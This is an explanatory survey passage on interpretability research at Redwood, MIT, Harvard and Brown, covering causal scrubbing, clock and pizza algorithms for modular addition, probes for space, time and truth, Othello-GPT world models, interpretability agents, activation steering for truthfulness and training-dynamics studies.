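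Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in California, developed a related test called causal scrubbing in 2022. It also starts with a causal model as its hypothesis, but it makes swaps that should leave the answer unchanged if the hypothesis is right. For example, the ones digits of 34 + 48 and 17 + 25 both sum to 12, so we could put the ones-digit activations from the first problem into the second and still expect 42. Scrubbing does this throughout the network, and for connections that don't matter under the hypothesis, it uses activations from random inputs. The score is how much of the network's performance remains. Geiger and colleagues object that scrubbing never intervenes on the causal model itself, and so never tests whether changing a variable changes the answer in the predicted way. But an interchange intervention leaves the rest of the network as it was, so a hypothesis can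 score well on IIA while omitting other parts of the network that the task needs, which scrubbing would reveal.

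## MIT: simple laws of learned structure, and models that track meaning

Two groups at MIT more often start with a network and look for structure in what it has learned, whereas the Stanford researchers write down an algorithm and test whether a network follows it. Max Tegmark, a physicist known for work in cosmology, looks for structure with a simple mathematical description, such as a circle, a straight line or a power law. Jacob Andreas comes from NLP and studies whether language models represent the situations their text describes. The groups overlap, and both men contributed to the first study below.

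### Two ways to add on a clock

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer trained on this task used trigonometry to solve it. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) later showed that similar networks often solve it in another way. The networks in that paper added on the equivalent of a 59-hour clock.

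The network learns a vector for each number, and in many trained networks these vectors lie on a circle. On our clock the number $n$ sits at an angle of $30n$ degrees, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°:

$$E_8 = (-0.5,\ -0.87) \qquad E_6 = (-1,\ 0)$$

**The clock algorithm** adds the two angles. The sum is 420°, which is the same as 60°, where 2 sits. To do this with coordinates, the network has to multiply them:

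$$\cos(240°+180°) = (-0.5)(-1) - (-0.87)(0) = 0.5$$
$$\sin(240°+180°) = (-0.87)(-1) + (-0.5)(0) = 0.87$$

The result, (0.5, 0.87), is the point for 2. Attention can do the multiplication because it multiplies vectors by weights that depend on the input.

**The pizza algorithm** averages the two vectors, which gives (−0.75, −0.43), a point inside the circle at 210°. All pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoints on one line through the centre, running from 30° to 210°. Each answer therefore owns a pair of opposite pizza slices. To get from the slice to the answer, the network has to double the angle, and it can do so roughly with absolute values, which feed-forward layers compute easily:

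$$x = |-0.75| - |-0.43| = 0.32$$
$$y = \frac{|-0.75-0.43| - |-0.75+0.43|}{\sqrt 2} = 0.61$$

This point, (0.32, 0.61), is at about 63°. The network scores each candidate by how well the candidate's point on the circle lines up with it. 2 scores highest at 0.69, followed by 3 at 0.61 and 1 at 0.58. Real networks use a more elaborate version of this method.

The pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the network can't use the midpoint to distinguish the two sums. Trained networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

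The two algorithms predict different scores for a candidate answer $c$, where $w$ depends on the spacing of the numbers on the circle:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor is the length of the averaged vector, which is 0.87 for 8 and 6 and zero for numbers opposite each other on the circle. The researchers fixed one network's attention weights so that it couldn't use them to multiply. In that network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle. The clock formula explained 75%, which might well have been considered a success if nobody had thought of the pizza formula.

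A standard transformer of the same size used the clock. As the researchers gradually increased attention from fixed to normal, networks switched quite sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at higher levels of attention. But only about a third of the one-layer networks had circular vectors, and the share was 6–12% among networks with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left the other networks' methods mostly unexplained. Subhash Kantamneni and Tegmark have since looked for clock-like structure in language models that do addition.

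### The quantization model: learning in pieces

Larger networks trained on more data make smaller errors, and the average error (the loss) falls along a smooth power law. Yet some individual abilities seem to appear suddenly at a certain size. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, tried to explain both with three assumptions:

1. What a network learns comes in indivisible pieces, each of which it either has or lacks. They called these quanta, after Max Planck's indivisible amounts of energy.
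2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first.
3. The frequency with which predictions need the $k$-th quantum follows a power law, $p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$.

Suppose each missing quantum adds the same error to every prediction that needs it. A network that has learned the first $n$ quanta then has an excess loss of

$$L_n - L_\infty \propto \sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

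where the last step approximates the sum by an integral. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ grows in proportion to the network's size $N$, so the excess loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. Data helps more slowly. If a network must see a quantum in use a fixed number of times to learn it, reaching the $n$-th takes about $n^{\alpha+1}$ times as many examples as the first, and the excess loss falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$ for $D$ examples. With $\alpha = 0.4$, a network ten times larger keeps 40% of its excess loss, while ten times more data leaves 52%.

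Michaud and colleagues first tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to predict whether the sum of three particular bits, out of 100, was odd or even. They made some subtasks much more common than others, following a power law. Networks learned each subtask rather abruptly, starting with the common ones, and the average over all subtasks gave a smooth curve.

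For real language, the researchers used the Pythia models, whose loss fell with an exponent of about 0.083. If the theory is right, the frequencies of the quanta should fall off with a slope of about −1.08. To find candidate quanta, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that would require similar adjustments to the model's weights. One group consisted of tokens that continue a numbered sequence. The sizes of the groups fell off with a slope of about −1.24, but the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result would also fit many other theories.

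The first assumption is the most doubtful. On most tokens, the Pythia models improved at several model sizes rather than at one. Michaud and colleagues can explain this if most predictions need many quanta, but they concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) presents a more general model, which seems to include theirs as a limiting case. In it, networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. The question matters for interpretability because, if knowledge does come in separate pieces, one could understand a network by listing them and perhaps translating each into something like code.

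### A map of the world inside Llama

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether language models have a "world model" by trying to extract a map from them. They collected about 20,000 to 40,000 names for each of six datasets, three of places and three of people, works or headlines with dates. They ran each name through Meta's Llama 2 models, saved the residual stream at its last token, and trained a linear probe to predict the latitude and longitude or the date from it.

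The probes worked well on new names. For the largest model, $R^2$ (the share of variation the probe explains) was 0.91 for places around the world. Probes with a hidden layer were hardly better, so the information is available in linear form.

But a probe could produce a decent world map from a model that knows no geography beyond which country each place is in. The probe could learn where France is from its training labels, then put everything with an "in France" feature there. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out whole countries, states or centuries when training the probe, and tested it on those. The error in the table is the share of other names whose predicted positions are closer to a name's true position than its own prediction is. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5.

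| Dataset (Llama 2, 70 billion parameters) | $R^2$ | Error, normal training | Error, whole block left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the US | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

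The error more than doubled for left-out countries but stayed far below chance. The probe tended to place these countries in the right direction from the others but in the wrong spot. The researchers took this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe must convert into ours. A hierarchy of regional features could give a similar result. Accuracy on dates fell much less when a century was left out, though a missing century may be easier to fill in because it lies on a line between its neighbours.

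They also looked for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probes. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they fixed one such "time neuron" at different values while the model completed sentences saying that a song, film or book "was written in 19". This changed the predicted decade in all three cases. The test is small, but it shows that the model uses the information, which the maps did not show.

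### The geometry of true and false

Samuel Marks, then at Northeastern, worked with Tegmark on a more abstract property, the truth of a statement. Other researchers had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, but Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that some of these probes failed on statements containing "not". The probes might have learned to recognise probable text instead. "The city of Paris is in France" is both true and probable, but the most probable country to complete "The city of Paris is not in…" is still France, which makes the statement false.

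Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built sets of simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, with negated versions of the first two. They used activation patching to find which vectors to study, replacing the vectors for "The city of Chicago is in Canada" with those for the same sentence about Toronto. The model's output depended on the vectors at the city's name, the end of the prompt and the end of the statement, including its full stop. In larger models, the vectors at the end of true and false statements on one topic formed visibly separate groups.

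The direction from false to true was not always the same across topics. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, it pointed opposite ways for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it pointed the same way for both, which suggests that a general notion of truth develops with size. In both models, probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations.

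To find a direction for truth, Marks and Tegmark simply subtracted the average vector of the false statements from that of the true ones:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

They then added $\theta$ while the model processed a false statement about Spanish, such as the claim that "fruta" means "goat", and asked the model whether the statement was true. In the table, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model became as confident in the false statement as it is in true ones. The baseline is logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe.

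| Direction learned from | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
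| Probable and improbable text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Both methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but the directions they found had very different effects in the smaller model. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which direction the model uses. The direction in the last row is harder to explain, because it came from text with no truth value. It may work because true Spanish statements also tend to be probable (the correlation is 0.95). Probes trained on probable text did worse than chance on some sets where truth and probability conflict, so the model must represent something beyond probability. Adding negated statements to the training data addresses the problem with "not", and it improved accuracy on other negated statements. But all the statements were simple and uncontroversial, so the direction could equally represent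 whether a statement is commonly believed.

### Reading and editing the state of a story

Andreas started from dynamic semantics, a theory from linguistics that treats the meaning of a text as the set of situations the text leaves open. Each new sentence updates that set. For example, after "the only thing in the chest is an old key" and "you pick up the key", a reader can infer that the chest is empty without being told.

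Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tested whether language models keep track of facts about the objects a text describes. They used two transformers, BART and T5, and two kinds of text: instructions for draining, pouring and mixing beakers of coloured liquid, and transcripts of a text adventure game. They trained each model further on these texts, ran passages through its encoder, and used a linear probe to try to recover every fact about each object as of the end of the passage. Both encoders process the whole passage at once, so even the vectors at a beaker's first mention can reflect what happens to it later.

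| Share of objects with every fact right | Beakers | Adventure game |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 96.9% |
| Probe on BART | 75.0% | 95.2% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9% | 74.5% |
| Assume that nothing changed | 62.7% | 74.1% |
| Guess the most common final state | 32.4% | 81.8% |

The margin over the simple strategies is moderate for the beakers and larger for the game. The probe on T5 recovered the complete world state in only 14.3% of beaker texts and 53.8% of game texts. Most of the ability came from the models' original training on general text. T5 without training on beakers reached 74.1%, while the best network trained only on beakers reached 62.8%.

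The researchers then edited the state in an experiment inspired by the Stanford group's swaps in BERT. They wrote two texts that began with the same beakers. Someone drains beaker 1 in the first text and beaker 2 in the second. They replaced the first text's vectors for the description of beaker 2 with those from the second text. No real text had produced this mixture, but if the vectors represent the beakers' contents, the model should now treat both beakers as empty and never propose to pour from either.

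With the mixed vectors, 75.4% of T5's next instructions were consistent with both beakers being empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% with the vectors from each text alone. For BART, 57.7% were consistent, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%. So the models use these representations when they generate text, though not reliably.

### A formula that fits, or a state that matters

Tegmark's group wants a short description that predicts the network's numbers. Its clearest success is the pizza formula, which predicts nearly every score a circle produces. Andreas's group looks for a represented state that determines what the model writes next, even if nobody can say how the model computed it. Li and colleagues, for example, don't explain how the encoder computes that a beaker is empty. Marks and Tegmark's work on truth partly meets both standards, because it finds a simple geometry and an intervention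 that changes the answer.

The physicists' laws may be simple because the problems they studied were simple. In the artificial task for the quantization model, the researchers put the power law into the data themselves, and in language the fit was loose. Still, researchers can catch a plausible but wrong explanation much more easily in a small problem than in a large model. They learned that networks of almost the same design add in different ways only by training many of them and comparing the results. I find this a convincing reason to test methods on small models, but it doesn't show that large models contain similarly simple laws.

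The objection to Andreas's approach is more philosophical. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, because it never has access to what the text is about. Li and colleagues answer with the narrower claim that the models' representations do what linguists' simplest models of meaning do, in that one can query, update and edit them. They acknowledge that this leaves open whether models can do the same for situations more complex than a few beakers. The Northeastern group has since studied harder cases, using stories in which characters hold different beliefs, and a Harvard team found a comparable representation in a model trained on moves in the board game Othello.

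### From labelling neurons to running experiments

Andreas also works with Antonio Torralba's vision group. Network dissection could label a neuron only with concepts from a fixed list. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced the list with free descriptions in a system called MILAN. They showed people the image regions that most activated each of 20,000 neurons in seven vision models, and three people described what each neuron's regions had in common. From these descriptions they trained MILAN to label new neurons. For a neuron with image regions $E$, it picks the description $d$ with the highest value of

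$$\log p(d \mid E) - 0.2\,\log p(d)$$

The first term favours descriptions people would give these regions, and the second penalises phrases they would use for almost any neuron. As an invented example, suppose people would call the regions "grass" with probability 0.10 and "grass near animals" with probability 0.08, but would use "grass" for 5% of all neurons and the longer phrase for only 0.1%. "Grass" scores −1.70 and "grass near animals" scores −1.14, so MILAN picks the longer phrase.

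MILAN's descriptions of units agreed with human descriptions better than network dissection's did, and they helped the researchers repair a classifier. The researchers trained the classifier on photographs, half of which had the correct label written in a corner, and tested it on photographs with random labels written there. MILAN described 300 of the 1,024 units as responding to text. Removing 13 of those 300 raised accuracy from 58.8% to 63.7%, while removing units without regard to their descriptions raised it by less than one percentage point.

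The labels can be wrong, though. MILAN described a neuron that responded to brass instruments, among other things, as detecting noodle dishes. *CoSy* (2024), which presents a method for evaluating such descriptions, notes that MILAN's reliance on its own labelled dataset limits its use elsewhere. A description of the examples that activate a neuron most strongly is also only a hypothesis about what the neuron does.

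*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, which tests its own hypotheses. In MAIA, a vision-language model (originally GPT-4V) writes programs that use a set of tools. To study a neuron, MAIA usually starts with the images that activate it most. If these show bow ties, MAIA can generate pictures of a bow tie on a child and on a pet, edit a photograph to replace the tie with a plain shirt, measure the neuron's response to each image, and revise its description of the neuron.

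Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 artificial neurons that detect chosen concepts, so that they could compare descriptions with a known answer. Human judges preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons and to those of human experts in 53%. In another test, a classifier had learned to associate dog breeds with backgrounds. MAIA chose 22 of the classifier's final-layer neurons as reliable signs of breed, and using only these raised accuracy from 73.1% to 83.7% when the backgrounds changed. Using 22 neurons chosen by a standard statistical method raised it to 75.7%. MAIA still needed supervision, because it sometimes looked mainly for evidence that confirmed its guess or drew conclusions from too few images.

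Other researchers have continued to build on MAIA. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapts MAIA's tools for an agent that can reuse results from earlier experiments. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA agent, limited to 25 rounds, to label visual concepts.

Andreas, Torralba and Tamar Rott Shaham have also moved from vision to circuits in language models, with colleagues at the Technion and Northeastern. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on six circuits that people had already analysed. The agent was given the components of each circuit and had to work out what each component does. It could use activation patching, the logit lens and attention patterns. Its explanations matched the published ones fairly well, but so did those of the same model when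 it received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments.

The researchers concluded that agreement with published work is a weak test. Claude showed signs of having memorised the findings on at least one of the tasks, and could guess others from superficial cues. The published explanations were also not always right. One attention head in a small Pythia model was labelled a "previous-token head", but across 150 ordinary texts it gave the most weight to the previous token only 42% of the time. Haklay and colleagues propose a further test that needs no expert answers, based on whether components can replace one another in the model.

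## Harvard: world models, visual tools and neuroscience

Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas came to interpretability from data visualisation, and their Harvard group studies whether a network builds a model of the world behind its data. Harvard's Kempner Institute for the Study of Natural and Artificial Intelligence brings interpretability researchers together with neuroscientists. Naomi Saphra, a research fellow there before she joined Boston University, argues that researchers can't explain a network's structure without knowing how that structure arose during training.

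### Othello-GPT

Andreas's group at MIT had shown that language models track the contents of a few beakers. Kenneth Li, a doctoral student at Harvard, and his co-authors looked for something similar in a model trained on a board game. The "world" of a game is just the board, and a short program can work out its exact state after any list of moves. The model, however, might only memorise which moves tend to follow which.

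In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can affect squares far away.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where players can place a disc, and the researchers gave it no information about the board or the rules. They trained one version on about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time for the championship version and 0.01% for the random version, compared with 93.29% before training. A model trained on games that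 left out one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%, so memorized games can't explain its accuracy.

They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Li and his co-authors concluded that the model represented the board in a nonlinear form.

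To test whether the model used this representation, they edited it. Suppose we want the model to treat a white disc on E6 as black. We take the activations $x$ at the latest move and adjust them by gradient descent until the probe reports the new board $B'$:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probe's output, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far that output is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The researchers repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers also receive information from earlier moves that still reflects the old board. They compared the $N$ legal moves on the edited board with the model's top $N$ predictions and counted the wrong and missing ones.

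Over 1,000 edits, the model made 0.12 errors on average, while its predictions without the edit would have had 2.68. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. No game in the model's training data led to these boards, so it must have computed the legal moves from the edited squares.

The group also used the edits to draw what they called a latent saliency map. They changed the state of each square inside the model and coloured the square by how much less likely the predicted move became. For the model trained on random games, the map mostly highlighted the discs that made the move legal. For the championship model, many other squares mattered too, as expected if it had learned strategy. Li and colleagues suggest that an experienced player might guess the random-game model's goal from its map alone. This is probably the clearest example of what the group's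 background in visualisation added, since a person who knows the game can check the explanation by eye.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Neel Nanda was impressed by the edits but suspicious of the nonlinear probe. In a weekend project described in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, he found a neuron that responded to one pattern of colours on odd moves and the reverse pattern on even moves. The model plays both sides, so he guessed that it records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black.

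A little algebra shows why this defeats a linear probe for colour. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let $t$ be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when $m$ and $t$ have the same sign. A linear probe that reads these two features computes $am + bt + c$, which should be positive for black and negative for white:

$$a + b + c > 0, \quad -a - b + c > 0 \quad \text{(black)}$$
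$$a - b + c < 0, \quad -a + b + c < 0 \quad \text{(white)}$$

Adding the two conditions for black gives $c > 0$, and adding the two for white gives $c < 0$, so no linear probe can satisfy all four conditions. A probe with a hidden layer can combine the two features itself.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested the idea systematically. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate, while linear probes for black, white and empty reached only 75%. The researchers could also edit the board by adding the probe's direction for, say, "mine" to the residual stream, without any gradient descent:

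| Average errors per edit | No edit | Edit with the nonlinear probe | Add a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Chris Olah had predicted an underlying linear representation, whereas Wattenberg had expected a truly nonlinear one. The result is therefore good evidence that networks store features as directions, at least in this model. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) later reported that the probe works even on a one-layer model, and *MetaOthello* (2026) reported that it also works on models trained on several variants of the game.

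The model's internal representation of the board doesn't explain everything the model does. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the model sometimes computes the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. It may be using a shortcut, since most empty squares are legal moves late in the game. But editing the board representation still changed the model's predictions in late positions, which suggests that it uses both the board and a shortcut.

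Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested Othello models differently, by giving each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and training the model further on a few examples. A model that generalises by board should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and should usually give different labels to different boards. Instead, the models tended to generalise by the set of legal next moves, which different boards can share. This doesn't contradict the results of the edits, because a model can compute the board for its original task without relying on it when it learns a new one.

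### Inference-time intervention

Li then moved from a game to language models. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA more truthful by changing its activations as it generated text. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people would get wrong because of false beliefs. For each attention head, they trained a linear probe to distinguish true answers from false ones. The best probe was 83.3% accurate, though many did no better than chance. LLaMA gave true answers to only about 32% of the questions. The researchers describe this as a gap between "knowing" and "telling", although judging an answer is also easier than writing one.

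The method selects the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. While the model writes each token, it shifts the output $h$ of each selected head:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

The direction $\theta$ runs from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones, as in Marks and Tegmark's work at MIT. The number $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of activations along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength, which was 15 in the main experiments. A shift of 15 standard deviations goes far beyond normal activations, and the researchers don't claim to understand what it does inside the model.

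The main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could be perfectly truthful by always replying "I have no comment". Vicuna, like Alpaca, is a version of LLaMA that follows instructions.

| Model | True and informative | True | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 30.5% → 43.5% | 31.6% → 49.1% | 25.7% → 25.9% |
| Alpaca | 32.5% → 65.1% | 32.7% → 66.6% | 27.8% → 31.9% |
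| Vicuna | 51.5% → 74.0% | 55.6% → 88.6% | 33.3% → 38.9% |

Alpaca's score doubled, but its multiple-choice results improved much less. Vicuna also became less informative. Its main score divided by its share of true answers fell from about 93% before the intervention to 84% after. For LLaMA, putting example questions and answers in the prompt worked better (49.5%) than the intervention, and combining the two gave 51.4%. Shifts in random directions had almost no effect. The directions from TruthfulQA also helped a little on three other sets of questions, with a rise from 46.6% to 51.3% on the set of real Google searches.

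Later researchers kept the idea but objected to applying the same shift everywhere. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) reports that this can turn correct answers into incorrect ones, and that a method that adjusts the strength to the answer did better on TruthfulQA. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) tested steering that makes models rely more on the text they are given. Accuracy rose when the text contained updated facts but fell significantly when it contained distracting material. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) concludes that existing evaluations often overestimate how reliable steering is in practice. So the original gains look real, but a better score on one benchmark doesn't show that a model has become more truthful in general.

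### Concepts in vision models

The Kempner Institute's work on vision models borrows more directly from neuroscience. Thomas Fel, who took his doctorate with a visual neuroscientist at Brown, joined as a research fellow in 2024 and worked with Demba Ba, a Harvard professor of electrical engineering. Fel told Lang (2026), in *A Beautiful Puzzle*, that interpretability researchers and neuroscientists had been using the same method, dictionary learning. In its sparse form, also known as sparse coding, it describes each vector of activity $x$ as a sum of a few entries $d_i$ from a large dictionary. It looks for the dictionary and the amounts $z_i$ that minimise

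$$\Big\|x - \sum_i z_i d_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises using too many entries. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) solves roughly the same problem, but uses a trained network to estimate the amounts in one step.

Retraining an SAE can change its dictionary, which makes it hard to say that the entries are the model's own concepts. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) keeps each entry close to a blend of real activations to make the dictionary more stable. On pictures of rabbits, this method found separate concepts for ears, face, body and paws, with more structure than an ordinary SAE's concepts. Researchers still dispute whether such features are the right units of explanation.

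Fel and his colleagues also studied how the features fit together. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles, but for many more if they may overlap slightly. With $N$ directions of length one, the largest overlap between any two must be at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n(N-1)}}$$

For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, this is only 0.03. A Grassmannian frame is an arrangement that makes the largest overlap as small as possible, and Fel says the features in a leading vision model resemble one. He compares it with the even spacing of pores on a pollen grain. Part of his argument is that the best dictionary methods share the same geometric assumptions, although nobody designed them to. That is suggestive, but what a method finds can also partly reflect its assumptions.

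### What neuroscience can and can't lend

Two of Ba's students, Shubham Choudhary and Sumedh Hindupur, founded PRISM ("Perspectives on Interpretability in Sciences and ML"), a Harvard reading club, in autumn 2025 to compare interpretability and neuroscience. Each session pairs an interpretability researcher with a neuroscientist or another scientist. In March 2026, one panel discussed whether an explanation should be faithful, useful or both. Another debated whether neurons, circuits, features or manifolds (curved surfaces in activation space) explain the most.

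In one talk, Sheridan Feucht of Northeastern presented a study of how a Llama model answers questions such as which month comes three months after November. The model adds 3 and 11 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. It uses the same 28 neurons for sums in other tasks. The model represents the months in a circle, but it doesn't add by moving around the circle, as the small networks at MIT did. A geometric pattern in the activations therefore doesn't show how the model computes with them.

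The dictionaries used in interpretability, and in part the probes, come from neuroscience. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares probes with the decoding analyses that neuroscientists use to read a stimulus or a decision from the activity of many cells. With either method, a high score may only reflect what could be predicted from simple properties of the input.

Interpretability researchers, however, avoid many of the practical limits of neuroscience. Neuroscientists usually record a small fraction of a brain's cells and, like medical researchers, can't rerun the same case with a different intervention. Fel prefers to call a network a "glass box" because everything in it is visible, though nobody yet knows what most of it means. Methods designed to cope with missing recordings are less useful here, but researchers still have to choose the right description. They can also train the same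 network again under different conditions, and Saphra's work depends on this.

### Saphra: explain a structure by how it arose

Saphra wrote her doctoral thesis at Edinburgh on how language models change during training. Her 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, compares researchers who study only finished models to naturalists who explained animals without evolution. Some structures in a trained model may be left over from an earlier stage of training, like the human tailbone, and others may be side effects that never had a function.

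Her main example is the selective neuron, which responds strongly to a single class of images. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she says that image classifiers perform better if researchers prevent such neurons from forming during training. This is compatible with Bau's finding that removing 20 units ruined a network's ability to recognise ski resorts, because a finished network can depend on units that a differently trained network would do better without. Saphra similarly objects to interventions on finished models because damage after removing a part may only mean that the rest of the network has come to depend on it.

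In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, including Saphra as last author, tested this approach on BERT. Researchers already knew that some of BERT's attention heads connect grammatically related words, such as "ugly" and "nests". Chen and colleagues trained BERT several times and measured these heads during training. The loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The grammatical heads appeared abruptly at the start of this drop, and soon afterwards the model got much better at choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair.

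The order suggests that the heads made the ability possible, but it doesn't prove it. The researchers therefore added a term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma(i,j)$$

Here $D(i)$ contains the words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive $\lambda$ discourages grammatical attention, and a negative one encourages it. These are the averages of three runs after 100,000 steps:

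| Grammatical attention during training | Loss (lower is better) | Grammar test (guessing gives 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Discouraged for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Penalizing the heads throughout training prevented the sudden improvement in grammar, so they seem to matter. But more grammatical attention wasn't better. Delaying the heads briefly helped slightly, perhaps because the model had time to learn other useful patterns first, though the benefit was no longer significant after longer training. The penalty also makes it harder for the model to use related words at all, so it may harm grammar in ways other than removing these heads.

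Saphra also treats random differences between training runs as evidence. If a structure and a behaviour vary together across many runs, they are more likely to be connected. In the BERT study, the strength of grammatical attention did not correlate with ability across runs, which is one reason the researchers wanted to intervene during training.

In *Position* (2026), Biderman, Khan and colleagues, including Saphra, extend the argument to AI research in general. They want a science that can predict a model's properties from its training, correct training that goes wrong, and eventually design training to give the desired result. They cite evidence that a circuit's general method stays fairly stable across training and model sizes while the components that carry it out change. An explanation that names a particular neuron may therefore describe an incidental feature of one model. Sparse autoencoders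 can also give plausible features for networks with random weights. So far, though, prediction works well mainly for the overall loss, and Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably predict which passages a large model will memorise.

Researchers who study finished models can reasonably reply that training affects a model's answers only through its final weights. In principle, they can therefore find out how a deployed model reaches an answer by studying the model alone. Nanda found the "mine" and "yours" code in Othello-GPT without looking at its training, and then used it to predict the effects of new edits. Researchers who study training also need to know what to measure, and work on finished models can show them. Other researchers had found BERT's grammatical heads in finished models before Chen and colleagues tracked how they formed, and Anthropic's researchers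 had worked out the mechanism of induction heads before they studied when these heads appear.

Saphra accepts in her essay that some simple claims, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property, can be made without studying a model's training history, and that causal claims need experiments as well as observation. Her case is strongest for questions about why a structure exists or whether another model will have it. Researchers can study these questions with open models such as Pythia, whose developers published versions saved throughout training, but companies rarely release such versions of their own models.

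## Brown: questions from cognitive science

Ellie Pavlick's group at Brown University takes its questions from theories of the human mind. Many cognitive scientists explain thought in terms of symbols, which are separate concepts that people combine in new ways using the same operations. Pavlick, who also works at Google DeepMind, asks whether neural networks learn such concepts and operations without having them built in.

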